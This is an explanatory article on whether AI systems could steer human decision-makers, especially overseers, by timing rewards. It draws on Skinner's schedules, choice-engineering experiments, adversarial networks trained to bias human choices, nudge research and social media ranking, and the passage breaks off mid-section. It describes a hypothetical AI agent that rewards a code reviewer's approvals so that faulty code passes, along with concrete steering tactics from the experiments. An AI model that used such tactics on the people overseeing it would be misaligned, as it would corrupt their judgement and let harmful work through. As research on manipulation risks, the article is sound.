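# Can an AI Steer Human Decision-Makers by Rewarding Their Choices?

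## What does it mean for an AI to steer people by rewarding their decisions?

Steering by reward means changing what someone chooses by controlling what happens after each choice. Shops do this with loyalty points, and parents do it with praise. An AI system can do it too, because the people who work with it regularly receive compliments, scores or agreement from it, and see their tasks move forward or stall. Psychologists have known for most of a century that consequences like these change behaviour. The newer questions are whether an AI could use them to steer people's decisions towards its own ends, and whether training could produce such a system without anyone intending it. Both questions are most pressing when those people are responsible for checking the AI.

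Suppose a reviewer at a software company approves or rejects code that an AI agent writes. After each approval, the agent thanks her, her productivity score goes up and the next task opens immediately. After each rejection, she has to fill in a form, read a long defence of the code and wait for a new version. Nobody has told her to approve more, and the extra steps all have an innocent explanation, since rework does take time. A few months later, she may be approving code that she would once have rejected.

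The imaginary reviewer illustrates the main terms. She is an overseer, a person whose task is to judge, approve, correct or stop what an AI does. Approval is the target option, the choice that the rewards favour. The choice bias is the share of her decisions that go to the target option. In a laboratory game with two equally good buttons, a share of 50% means no bias. A real review queue has no such clear baseline, because most of the code may deserve approval anyway.

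### How rewards change behaviour

Reinforcement is any consequence that makes the behaviour just before it more likely. *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, a 1957 American Scientist article by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, describes how he measured this effect in hungry pigeons. When a bird pecked a plastic disc, a tray of grain came within reach for about four seconds, and the bird then pecked faster. After Skinner disconnected the tray, the pecking fell back to its old rate or below it.

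Few actions in ordinary life are rewarded every time, so Skinner spent much of his effort studying the reward schedule, the rule that determines when a reward arrives and for which choice. A schedule can depend on the time elapsed or the number of choices made, and the required time or number can be fixed or variable.

| Schedule | When the reward comes | Typical behaviour | A version for the reviewer |
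|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | For the first response after a set time, such as ten minutes | A pause after each reward, then faster and faster responding | A badge for the first approval of each hour |
| Variable interval | For the first response after a time that varies around an average | One steady rate | Thanks at unpredictable times of day |
| Fixed ratio | After a set number of responses, such as 210 | A high rate, with a short pause after each reward | A badge for every ten approvals |
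| Variable ratio | After a number of responses that varies around an average | A very high rate, even at a net loss | Praise after some approvals and not others |

Piece-rate pay is a fixed-ratio schedule, and gambling machines run on variable ratios. Rewarding a behavior less often does not necessarily reduce it. When Skinner first gave food for only one bar press a minute, he was amazed to see the number of presses go up, according to *Schedules of Reinforcement* (2015), a reissue of the book he wrote with Charles Ferster. The effects can also outlast the rewards. One pigeon that had long worked at 900 pecks per reward pecked 73,000 times in the four and a half hours after the food was cut off.

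People show similar patterns in simple tasks. James Holland, a researcher whose work Skinner describes, sat people in a dark room with a dial that they could see only by pressing a button for a flash of light. Their job was to correct the pointer whenever it strayed. When it strayed every three minutes, they learned to look seldom just after a correction and more often as the next one came due. So consequences can change how often people look, even when looking is their job. Skinner thought clocks and counters gave people an advantage over pigeons, but that without them people did little better.

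These findings don't apply directly to the reviewer, because Skinner's curves mostly record how often an animal acts, whereas steering concerns which of two things a person picks. Later experimenters have tested steering itself, using two-button games in which an algorithm times the payouts.

Almost anything people value can serve as the reward. Money and points are obvious choices, and people easily recognize them as rewards. Praise and agreement work because other people's approval has usually led to further good things. Saving effort also works. In Murray Sidman's experiments, which Skinner's article also covers, rats pressed a lever steadily for hours when the only reward was postponing an electric shock. A reviewer who avoids filling out a form by approving something is rewarded in a similar but much milder way. An AI can also give people the pleasure of having been right by confirming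 their decisions, good or bad. In Skinner's view, a reward can shape behavior even if nobody notices the connection between the act and its consequence.

A reward can only favour one choice over another if it depends on the choice. This separates the reviewer's case from the more common complaint about flattering chatbots. Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, object to approval that stays the same whatever the user does. Such approval doesn't teach a reviewer to prefer accepting over rejecting, or the reverse. It might still reward the user for coming back or make her more certain of what she already thought, but those are different effects that need different evidence.

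### Two loops at once

People also reward chatbots during training, before the chatbots are in use and rewarding people. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare answers and pick the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the developers adjust the chatbot until the second model scores its answers highly. This is a form of approval training, because people reward the chatbot for producing what they approve of.

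Compton and Nagendran argue that raters who have to choose the more "helpful" or "empathetic" answer tend to favour the agreeable one, so the chatbot learns to agree, and users then receive that agreement as feedback. The result is usually called sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or praise users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Their paper is a perspective piece and reports no experiment of its own.

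*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI teamwork, presents the double loop as a goal, and nothing about it is sinister in itself. People teach the system what they want, and its explanations and feedback change how they decide. The review's example is a tool that explains events to a team of people and AI agents after a joint task, such as building something in Minecraft, so that the people and agents understand each other better next time.

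In many products, the two loops involve different people, because paid raters train the system and customers use it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose training directly on users' everyday conversations, with a reward model that takes each user's long-term history into account. The same person would then give the rewards and receive them. The reviewer would be in this position if her company fed her approvals back into the agent's training. Training would reward and strengthen any habit of the agent's that made her approve more often. This is an influence incentive, which can be stated mathematically: a system scores higher if it changes the person who scores it.

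### Persuasion, coercion and teaching

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes persuasion as offering someone reasons they can think over, and coercion as narrowing their options until only one makes sense. Both usually happen openly. The agent is persuading the reviewer if it shows her a test that the code passes, while the company would be coercing her if it fired anyone who rejected more than one submission in twenty.

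Steering by reward falls somewhere between persuasion and coercion, because thanking people gives them no reason for their choice, and making them fill out a tedious form takes away none of their options. The nearest human parallel may be an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026). A doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced and could refuse, but he takes the drug to avoid the awkwardness of upsetting the doctor.

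Teaching is harder to distinguish from this kind of steering, because teachers often reward decisions too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that picks the order of a student's maths exercises. The system's whole purpose is to change what the student believes, and a student can meaningfully agree to that. So influence alone cannot be what is wrong in the reviewer's case.

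Steering differs from good feedback in what the reward depends on. Good feedback, as Compton and Nagendran describe it, varies with how well the person did. Suppose that 20 of every 100 submissions are faulty. A good trainer would reward the reviewer for approving the 80 sound submissions and rejecting the 20 faulty ones, but the agent rewards her for approving all 100. Both reward the same decision on the 80 sound submissions, so for most of the day the steering looks like good coaching. On the other 20, approval is wrong, but it is a correct-seeming decision because the feedback makes it look right.

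### When steering becomes manipulation

Philosophers and computer scientists have not agreed on what manipulation is. Susser and colleagues define it as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weak points in how a person decides. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see, and does not require intent or harm. Carroll and colleagues sort existing definitions by whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it does so with intent, how covert the influence is, and whether it does harm. They do not settle on one definition.

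Intent makes a large practical difference. If nobody planned the reviewer's reward schedule, then on Susser and colleagues' definition nobody has manipulated her, even if she lets many faults through. Carroll and colleagues suggest a weaker kind of intent, which a machine could have if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They admit that there is no agreed way to measure this. Some philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry require even less. Marcia Baron requires only the aim of getting one's way and recklessness about the means, and Michael Klenk requires only a lack of concern for whether the influence gives people real reasons. A company that never checked how its approval screen affected its reviewers could meet Klenk's standard.

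Concealment is also an awkward test for manipulation, because the reviewer can see the thanks and the score but may not see the rule behind them or how they have affected her judgement. The encyclopedia also points out that nagging and guilt trips are familiar kinds of manipulation, and hardly anyone fails to notice them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that sometimes backfires. It seems about right to treat covertness as a warning sign of manipulation but not as a requirement for it.

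The definitions tend to focus on harm to the person being influenced. One test that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful to someone only if she would have been better off on balance without it. The reviewer might have pleasant days and an excellent score, and so not count as harmed, while the people who run the faulty code suffer for it. A definition that required harm to the target would therefore exclude the case that matters for oversight.

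For these reasons, manipulation is best defined broadly here, as influence that gets around a person's reasoning, usually without their noticing. Conditioning is a standard example in the philosophical literature. But according to the encyclopedia, popular accounts, and some philosophical ones, almost certainly exaggerate wildly how well conditioning works on people. That is a serious objection to the reviewer's story, and only experiments can answer it.

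### Three ways it could come about

In the simplest case, an AI steers people by rewarding their decisions because a designer wants it to. A manager who needs faster releases could order a screen that makes approval pleasant and rejection tiresome. Many of the ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) believed that the chatbot's flattery was a business decision meant to keep them engaged. Others attributed it to how the model was trained, and some blamed users themselves. These are guesses from outside the company, but the same flattery does fit quite different explanations.

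A system can also learn to steer people through training. Carroll and colleagues note that a system trained on approval, clicks or watch time could score well by manipulating people, whatever its designers intended. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on feedback from simulated users. Systems much simpler than language models can steer people too. The encyclopedia's hypothetical example is an algorithm that tries out different content, layouts and notifications and keeps whichever ones increase some target behaviour. It could easily end up with tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

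Finally, a system might pursue a goal of its own and reward approvals because they help it reach that goal. Carroll and colleagues mention the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances and manipulating others can help a player win. An agent that needed its code in production for some further purpose would similarly benefit from a compliant reviewer. In principle, a test could distinguish this from drift. If approvals stopped serving the goal, an agent that understood this should change its behaviour, while a habit left over from training should persist until someone retrained the model.

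A real case may move from one category to another. If a company notices that reviews go quickly with a system that has drifted into steering people, and keeps the system for that reason, it has become a designer who wants the steering, even if it wrote no code.

### The claims to test

The reviewer's story describes a real danger only if four things are true, and no known study has tested all four together. The first is that rewards controlled by a machine can shift people's choices in work they care about, as well as in laboratory games. The second is that AI systems come to use rewards this way, by any of the three routes.

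Then the people who oversee AI have to be exposed to those rewards in a way that the usual safeguards miss. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) lists what effective oversight requires: the power to intervene, enough understanding of the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. The reviewer could formally have all of these, including a working reject button and permission to press it. But the rewards affect her willingness to press it, which the list does not include.

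The last claim is that the damage goes unnoticed for long enough to matter. If the faulty code crashed the same afternoon, the company would soon find out what its reviewer had been approving, and the crash would discourage her from approving similar code. The danger is greatest when mistakes are discovered late or never, and the record in the meantime shows a fast reviewer with a rising score.

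## Can a machine shift people's choices just by timing their rewards?

A machine can do this in a simple game. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) describes the game that most of the evidence comes from. A player picks one of two buttons, 100 times in a row. Some picks earn a cent and the rest earn nothing. After each pick, the player learns whether the chosen button paid, but not whether the other would have. A hidden program places the rewards and must assign exactly 25 to each button. On any turn, it can put a reward on one button, both or neither.

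Because of the 25-reward rule, neither button is better. Someone who pressed only the left button would collect 25 cents, as would someone who pressed only the right, and random pressing would also earn 25 cents on average. The rule prevents a program from steering people by paying for one button and never for the other, so it can influence them only through the timing of rewards. The designer picks one button as the target option, and if a group of players presses it much more than half the time, the timing has worked.

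### Why a missed reward teaches nothing

A basic model of learning called Q-learning shows how this is possible. A simulated player keeps an estimate, Q, of how much each button pays. After each press, the estimate for the pressed button changes by this rule:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the press earned a reward and 0 if it didn't. The learning rate, α, sets how far one result moves the estimate. The table shows a player with α = 0.3 whose estimates both start at 0.

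| Turn | Button pressed | Where the program put a reward | Q for the target | Q for the other button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target | Target | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | Target | Target | 0.51 | 0 |
| 3 | Target | Target | 0.66 | 0 |
| 4 | Target | Other | 0.46 | 0 |
| 5 | Target | Target | 0.62 | 0 |
| 6 | Other | Neither | 0.62 | 0 |

Three rewards raise the target's value from 0 to 0.66. On turn 4, the program puts a reward on the other button while the player is pressing the target. The player never sees that reward, so the other button's value stays at 0, but the reward still counts toward the 25 the program must assign to that button. When the player first tries the other button on turn 6, they get no reward.

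The model also needs a rule for turning values into choices. In a common version, the chance of pressing the target is 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is the target's value minus the other button's, and β sets how strongly the gap affects the choice. With β = 3, that chance is 88% after turn 3 and still 80% after the unrewarded press on turn 4. So the program can leave some target presses unrewarded and the player will probably still choose the target. It has to leave most of them unrewarded, because it has only 25 rewards for 100 turns.

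Good timing is hard to find by intuition. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to fix the rewards in advance. Dan and Loewenstein first tried a common-sense schedule on simulated Q-learners, with all the target button's rewards at the start and all the other button's at the end. It produced a bias of only 55%. A schedule optimised for Q-learners reached 64%, and a program that adapted to each player's choices reached 70%. But when they optimised for CATIE, a different model of choice, and tested the results on Q-learners, the bias fell to 53% for the fixed schedule and 52% for the adaptive one, both lower than the common-sense schedule had produced.

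This matters because people are not Q-learners. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026), 862 people chose repeatedly among four options whose payouts drifted over time. The best Q-learning-type model predicted 60.6% of the choices of people outside its training data, compared with 25% for guessing. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries forward a memory of it, predicted 68.3%. Replacing the Q-learning formula with a more flexible one barely helped. One running number per option seems to hold too little of what people remember. The table above is therefore useful for understanding why hidden rewards work, but a poor guide to steering real people.

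### Practising on imitation people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a recurrent network to imitate people rather than choosing a theory of learning. They used Dan and Loewenstein's published records of 484 people who had played the button game under ordinary schedules. The network received each choice and its result, and predicted the next press. It had only ten units, according to their *Supplementary Information*.

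Next they trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the imitator. On every turn the adversary decided whether each button would hold a reward, and it scored a point whenever the imitator pressed the target. It learned by trial and error which placements earned the most points over a whole game. It could read the imitator's internal state, which gave it an estimate of the imitator's next press on each turn. The software enforced the 25-reward rule throughout. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than anyone could run with live players.

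Finally, Dezfouli and colleagues recruited 157 new people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The imitator now only tracked each person's presses to update its internal state, and the adversary used that state to place the next rewards. On average, people pressed the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the imitator, so the adversary kept most of its effect on real people. One possible reason for the drop is that the new recruits differed from the people whose choices had trained the imitator.

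The adversary had no psychology built into it, yet its tactics in simulated games are easy to recognize. It rewarded the target several times in a row at the start. Once the player was choosing the target consistently, it rewarded that choice less often, much as Skinner did with his pigeons, and assigned the other button's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to press it. If the player switched buttons, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to try the other button once, find nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other button just as they went back, so they missed it.

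The same method works on Q-learners. An adversary trained to steer them got them to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but it used a noticeably different strategy. In the first half of the game, it rewarded the target a few times and never rewarded the other button. Near the end, it used up the other button's rewards while rewarding the target more often to offset their effect.

Dezfouli and colleagues then swapped the opponents. The adversary trained on human choices got Q-learners to choose the target option only 55.2% of the time, and the one trained on Q-learners got the human imitator to choose it 58.1% of the time. Both swaps used simulated players, so the 58.1% is an estimate of how people would respond. But the drop is large, and it fits Dan and Loewenstein's earlier simulations. Steering people this way requires a decent model of them. For this game, the records of 484 strangers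 were enough to build one. A company that runs a review tool would have far richer records of its own reviewers, although their decisions would be much harder to model than button presses.

### Inducing mistakes and winning trust

Dezfouli and colleagues also applied the method to a task with no rewards to time. In a go/no-go task, people press the space bar when they see a common shape and hold back when they see a rare one. The common shape appeared on 90% of the 350 turns. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it had no information about how the person was doing. It was trained against an imitator that had been trained on data from 770 people. The 139 people who then faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

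Rearranging the same items led to about 23% more errors. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes on them, but kept them spread out because a cluster would have made people more careful. The result concerns split-second reactions and a different kind of influence from steering by reward, but checking work often has the same form. A reviewer who approves most items also has to stop herself from approving the rare bad one, and an AI that submits the work could control the order in which it arrives.

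The third experiment was a trust game with small but real conflicts of interest. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units of money and could pass any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the trustee decided how much to give back. The adversary played the trustee, and its repayments were the rewards for the investor's trust.

The researchers trained two versions that differed only in what they were rewarded for. MAX was rewarded for its own total earnings, while FAIR lost points for any gap between its earnings and the investor's at the end of the game. Against 209 people, MAX repaid generously in the early rounds, sharply cut its repayments later and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early in the game, MAX would return as much as 75% to encourage a larger investment next time. It earned significantly more than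 FAIR, and more than a trustee who repaid at random. FAIR played against 155 people and ended with a smaller gap in earnings than either. For an investment of 10 units, it typically returned about 30% of the tripled sum, which left both sides with about 20.

MAX and FAIR were both generous in the first rounds, when investments were low, so an investor could not easily have told which one they were playing with.

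### A competition to steer strangers

Dan and Loewenstein had designed the button game for the Choice Engineering Competition. Researchers could submit a fixed schedule or a program that adapted as it went along. The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited through Mechanical Turk and assigned more of them to the entries that were doing well.

The winner used no mathematical model of the player. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) named it RaCaS, for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", and describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* as an attempt to exploit people's liking for order. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of its designers, the idea came from watching colleagues try early versions in the lab and hearing them repeatedly say they had figured out the logic.

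RaCaS gives them some logic to figure out. Someone who sticks with the target finds a regular pattern, which slowly stretches and then tightens again:

| Turns | Presses of the target per reward |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | 2 |
| 12–25 | 3 |
| 26–40 | 4 |
| 41–60 | 5 |
| 61–80 | 4 |
| 81–100 | 3 |

If the player tries the other button, the pattern stops and resumes only when the player commits to the target again. After ten unrewarded presses in a row, the program switches to an easier pattern to draw the player back. The program places the other button's rewards on turns when the target also carries a reward, so that anyone following the pattern will miss them. It saves any that remain for the final turns.

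Across 262 people, RaCaS produced an average bias of 69.8%, combining results from two slightly different versions that scored 70.4% and 69.2%. The close agreement between the versions suggests that luck, which usually helps the winner of a contest, played only a small part in this result. The same team's best fixed schedule reached about 64%, so adapting to the player seems to have added several percentage points.

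It is less clear whether the pattern itself attracted people. About three quarters of the rewards players found were on the target, and pressing the target was rewarded more often than pressing the other button. Anyone learning from rewards alone would have come to prefer the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think people value regularity for its own sake, but they accept that their data cannot separate this from a sense of control, a dislike of risk or other explanations. Dezfouli's adversary, which used no theory about patterns, also got 70% in the same game.

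Players were trying to earn as many rewards as they could, but those RaCaS steered most tended to earn fewer. RaCaS players earned about 25 rewards each, no better than random pressing. Those who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time earned 28 on average, while the rest earned 24.6. People who kept exploring could collect the rewards that RaCaS had left for the end. Part of the difference in earnings may come from the kind of person who explores, but the pattern matches what the schedule was built to do.

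### Pennies and empty choices

Being steered also cost players about three cents. They received 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each reward, and few people would think hard about such a small loss. A sceptic could reasonably say that RaCaS steered people who had no reason to resist.

But each reward was also only a cent, and it still changed what people did. Bigger payouts would make the rewards more attractive, but they would also make it more worthwhile to check the other button, and these experiments can't show which effect would be stronger. In the game, the cent is both the reward and everything that's at stake, whereas in most jobs the reward and the stakes are separate. For example, the thanks that the imaginary code reviewer gets for an approval is separate from the harm caused by a fault she lets through.

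A more serious problem is that the buttons mean nothing. The player's only evidence about them is their past payouts, so following the rewards is sensible. The program misleads people by controlling which payouts they see, and they then reason normally from a bad sample. This differs greatly from the popular picture of conditioning, in which rewards override what a person thinks, so it doesn't settle whether such accounts are wildly exaggerated, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy complains. A code reviewer, by contrast, can read the code. Thanks from the agent is no evidence of whether the code works, and to steer her it would have to compete with what she can see for herself.

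The games were also short. In RaCaS the bias grew through most of the 100 turns, but nobody followed the players afterwards to see whether any preference lasted. A real reviewer makes thousands of decisions over months, so rewards have more time to influence her, but she also has more time to notice something odd.

Averages also hide a lot of variation between people. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues ranked their 262 players by bias. The ninth stayed with the target almost throughout, while the 207th was only weakly biased. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 paper by George, Iyer and colleagues on a method for auditing reward schedules, classed 36% of people as resistant. An average of 70% doesn't mean that any given person will choose the target seven times in ten. The average may not matter much to someone who wants to push bad work past a group of reviewers, if they can find out which reviewers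 are easy to steer and send the work to them.

### Do nudges work at all?

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call RaCaS a nudge, meaning a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose as before, such as making one option the default. Researchers have tested nudges in hospitals, canteens and tax offices, and they disagree about whether nudges have any effect on average. If the nudges that governments have tried mostly fail, there is reason to doubt that a grateful message after each approval would achieve much.

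The dispute began with a 2022 meta-analysis in which Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium. But journals prefer positive results, so many failures may have gone unpublished. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), and the average fell to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues tried three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022) and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

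The title of Maier's paper overstates its results. Overall, the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, they found an average effect of 0.11 and weak evidence that nudges work. The evidence against an effect was strong for nudges that only give people information, but inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, which are closer to a screen that makes rejection tedious.

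Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, reject averaging the effects of the pooled studies. Among the food studies in the pool, the largest effect came from a cafeteria where people ate more pasta when served bigger portions. The smallest came from moving vegetarian dishes to their own section of a menu. You can't learn the effect of either change from the average of the two. Barbara Rolls, who ran the pasta study, told them that it had not involved a nudge.

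Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) raises a more technical objection. In the raw data, 91% of the effects are positive. The correction methods assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a centre near zero implies many unpublished negative results. Those results may exist, but the same data could also arise without them if most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. Using a method based only on the positive results, Replication Index estimates their average true effect at 0.37, with a range of 0.14 to 0.60. That supports the view that some nudges work, but the method can't show how often they fail or backfire because it excludes negative results.

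*Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that DellaVigna and Linos obtained the records of 126 trials by government nudge units, covering 23 million people. These nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals. If the units' records include every failure, as DellaVigna and Linos assumed, nudges work at scale, but much less well than the published studies suggest. If some failures are missing, the true average is probably smaller still.

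None of this casts much doubt on the button game result. The organizers released the data for every entry in the competition, so nobody could hide the failures, and a bias of 70% is large for this field. The nudge literature is a reason for caution about such effects outside the lab, but it mostly covers single prompts or fixed arrangements, whereas RaCaS responded to every choice a person made.

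Two results from *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* are closer to the reviewer's situation. Nudges that used small non-financial rewards, such as stamps with smiley faces, had an average effect of 0.39, but this comes from only five studies, and the range of plausible values just includes zero. Making an option inconvenient had a larger average effect, 0.67, also from five studies, and its range excludes zero. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that the form the reviewer has to fill in after a rejection is more likely to steer her than the thanks she gets for an approval.

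### From buttons to expert decisions

Professionals do respond to changes like these in serious work. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a 2026 review, covers attempts to nudge clinicians to talk with patients about what they want from their treatment. On average, the nudges roughly quadrupled the odds of such a conversation. But the studies varied so widely that a new one could plausibly find anything from a large fall in the odds to a 47-fold rise, and none of the randomized trials was at low risk of bias. Few doctors would object to these conversations anyway, and it is easier to prompt people to do something they already think is right than to get them to approve something they would otherwise reject.

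Players in the button game have no opinion about the buttons until they start receiving rewards, whereas an expert overseeing an AI usually has evidence and training, and often a professional reputation to protect. If timed rewards can move expert decisions at all, they should do so most easily where the evidence is evenly balanced. A reviewer who can't decide about an ambiguous piece of code is in something like the player's position, and a well-timed reward could settle her decision. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the same reward would get her to approve code she can see is broken.

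In other ways the game is harder for the machine than a workplace would be. Dezfouli's adversary and RaCaS both had to assign half of their rewards to the wrong button and hide them. An AI agent at work wouldn't have to do this. It could thank the reviewer for every approval and never for a rejection, and it could combine the thanks with slower service, longer arguments and a choice of what to submit when. So the 70% figure is not an upper limit for real work or a prediction of what would happen there.

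A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give professional reviewers code with known faults, have the system reward one group for every approval and another for every correct decision, and count the faults each group lets through. None of the teams described here has run that experiment.

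## Do social media feeds already train their users in this way?

Social media feeds do this to some extent. Billions of people use social media, and many of them post something, see how many likes it gets and then decide what to post next. A ranking program strongly affects the number of likes. There is good evidence that feeds change what people do on a platform. The evidence that feeds change what people believe is mixed, and the effects are small. There is almost no evidence that a ranking system improves its own results by changing people's minds. People often talk as if the evidence about behavior proved the other two claims.

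### How a feed affects who gets likes

Most large platforms order posts by how users are likely to react to them. X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its main feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, and updated it in May. In the accompanying documentation, X (2026) describes a system that gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, adds posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before, and removes duplicates and muted accounts. A model based on Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, then looks at the user's past likes, replies and shares. For each post, it predicts the probability of 15 reactions, including liking it, replying, lingering over it, following its author and blocking its author. The post's score is a weighted sum:

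Score = Σ (weight × probability of the reaction)

The highest-scoring posts go to the top, after some adjustments such as spreading out posts by the same author. The example below uses invented weights and probabilities.

| Reaction | Weight | Holiday photo | Angry political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 10% | 6% |
| Reply | 10 | 1% | 4% |
| Block the author | −50 | 0% | 0.2% |
| **Score** | | **0.20** | **0.36** |

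The angry post ranks higher, even though fewer viewers would like it, because replies carry so much weight in this formula. With a smaller weight on replies, the photo would rank higher. The real weights matter a great deal, and platforms change them often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* pointed out after an earlier release of the code. In that version, a predicted bad reaction counted heavily against a post. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questions whether releasing part of the code makes the ranking much clearer.

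The formula is about the reader, but it also affects the post's author. A post near the top of the feed reaches more people, so it has more chances to collect likes. The ranking program and the readers who decide whether to like the post therefore together set the author's reward schedule.

### Do people post more when they get more likes?

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether likes affect posting the way food affects lever-pressing in rats. They analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. In their model, each person decides how long to wait before posting again. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes. The more likes someone's posts are getting, the more they miss by waiting,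 so they should post again sooner.

On Instagram, people waited about 18% less time between posts, or roughly eight hours less, when their recent rate of reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, the gaps were 8%, 16% and 18% shorter. The learning model also described about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model in which each person posts at a fixed average rate.

A model that assumes people post at a fixed rate is easy to outperform. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, using data from 2,696 Twitter users. They compared seven models, including one in which people keep up their own recent pace regardless of likes. The best models combined learning from likes with habit, and they fitted the data better than Lindström's model. When a post got more likes than the user's recent posts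 had led them to expect, the user tended to post again sooner. The models without reward learning could not reproduce that pattern. Habit was stronger in people who posted most often, so the heaviest users may not be the easiest to influence with a few more likes.

Records like these can't fully establish that likes cause posting. A gardener might post more photos and get more likes in June because the flowers are better then, without either increase causing the other. To test for a causal effect, Lindström and colleagues ran a 25-minute experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted to an audience that seemed to consist of other participants. The researchers controlled the likes, giving each post between 0 and 9 in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. This supports a causal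 effect, although the session was short and participants had little else to do.

All of this is about how often people post, but steering means influencing which of two things they choose, as explained in the earlier discussion of Skinner's pigeons.

### Do likes teach people to be outraged?

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) looked at the content of posts. They trained a program to recognise moral outrage, defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish someone. They ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the others about a passenger being dragged off a United Airlines flight.

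If someone's outraged tweets received twice the usual number of likes and shares on one day, the model predicted 2–3% more outrage from that person the next day, or about one more outraged tweet from someone who would otherwise have sent 40. The estimate accounts for how much the person tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. It also held up when the researchers allowed for events that might have angered everyone on a particular day.

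Brady and colleagues argue that such a small effect could add up over time and across a whole network. It could, but multiplying it by the number of days in a year isn't a sound way to estimate the total, because current likes had less effect on people who had been on Twitter longer. These users may have made their largest adjustments early on, as the researchers suggest.

The team also ran two experiments with 120 people each. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose one of two political tweets to post, one outraged and one neutral, and then saw how many likes it got. When outraged tweets got more likes, participants chose them increasingly often. In the second experiment, neutral tweets got more likes for half of the participants, and those people learned to choose neutral tweets. Like the players in the button game, participants had an incentive to collect likes. The experiments show that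 people can learn which tone gets more likes, but not how far they would change their tone if they had something they wanted to say.

The tweets participants saw also influenced their choices. Before the rounds began, participants scrolled through a feed from their supposed new network. If most of its tweets were outraged, they were more likely to pick an outraged tweet in the first round, before they had received any likes, and they then learned less from the likes. On Twitter itself, likes also had weaker effects on people in politically extreme networks. A ranking program can therefore influence what people write by showing them examples, as well as by affecting their rewards.

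These results concern what people write, and the researchers did not measure how angry anyone felt. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people how outraged they had been when they wrote their tweets, and found that readers consistently overestimated it. If likes encourage people to sound angrier than they are, readers could come to overestimate how much other groups hate them.

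### What happens when researchers change the ranking?

The best way to test whether feeds change beliefs is to change some people's feeds at random. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this in the summer of 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They paid American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the platform's ranked feed or a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts, and 4,965 people finished the study.

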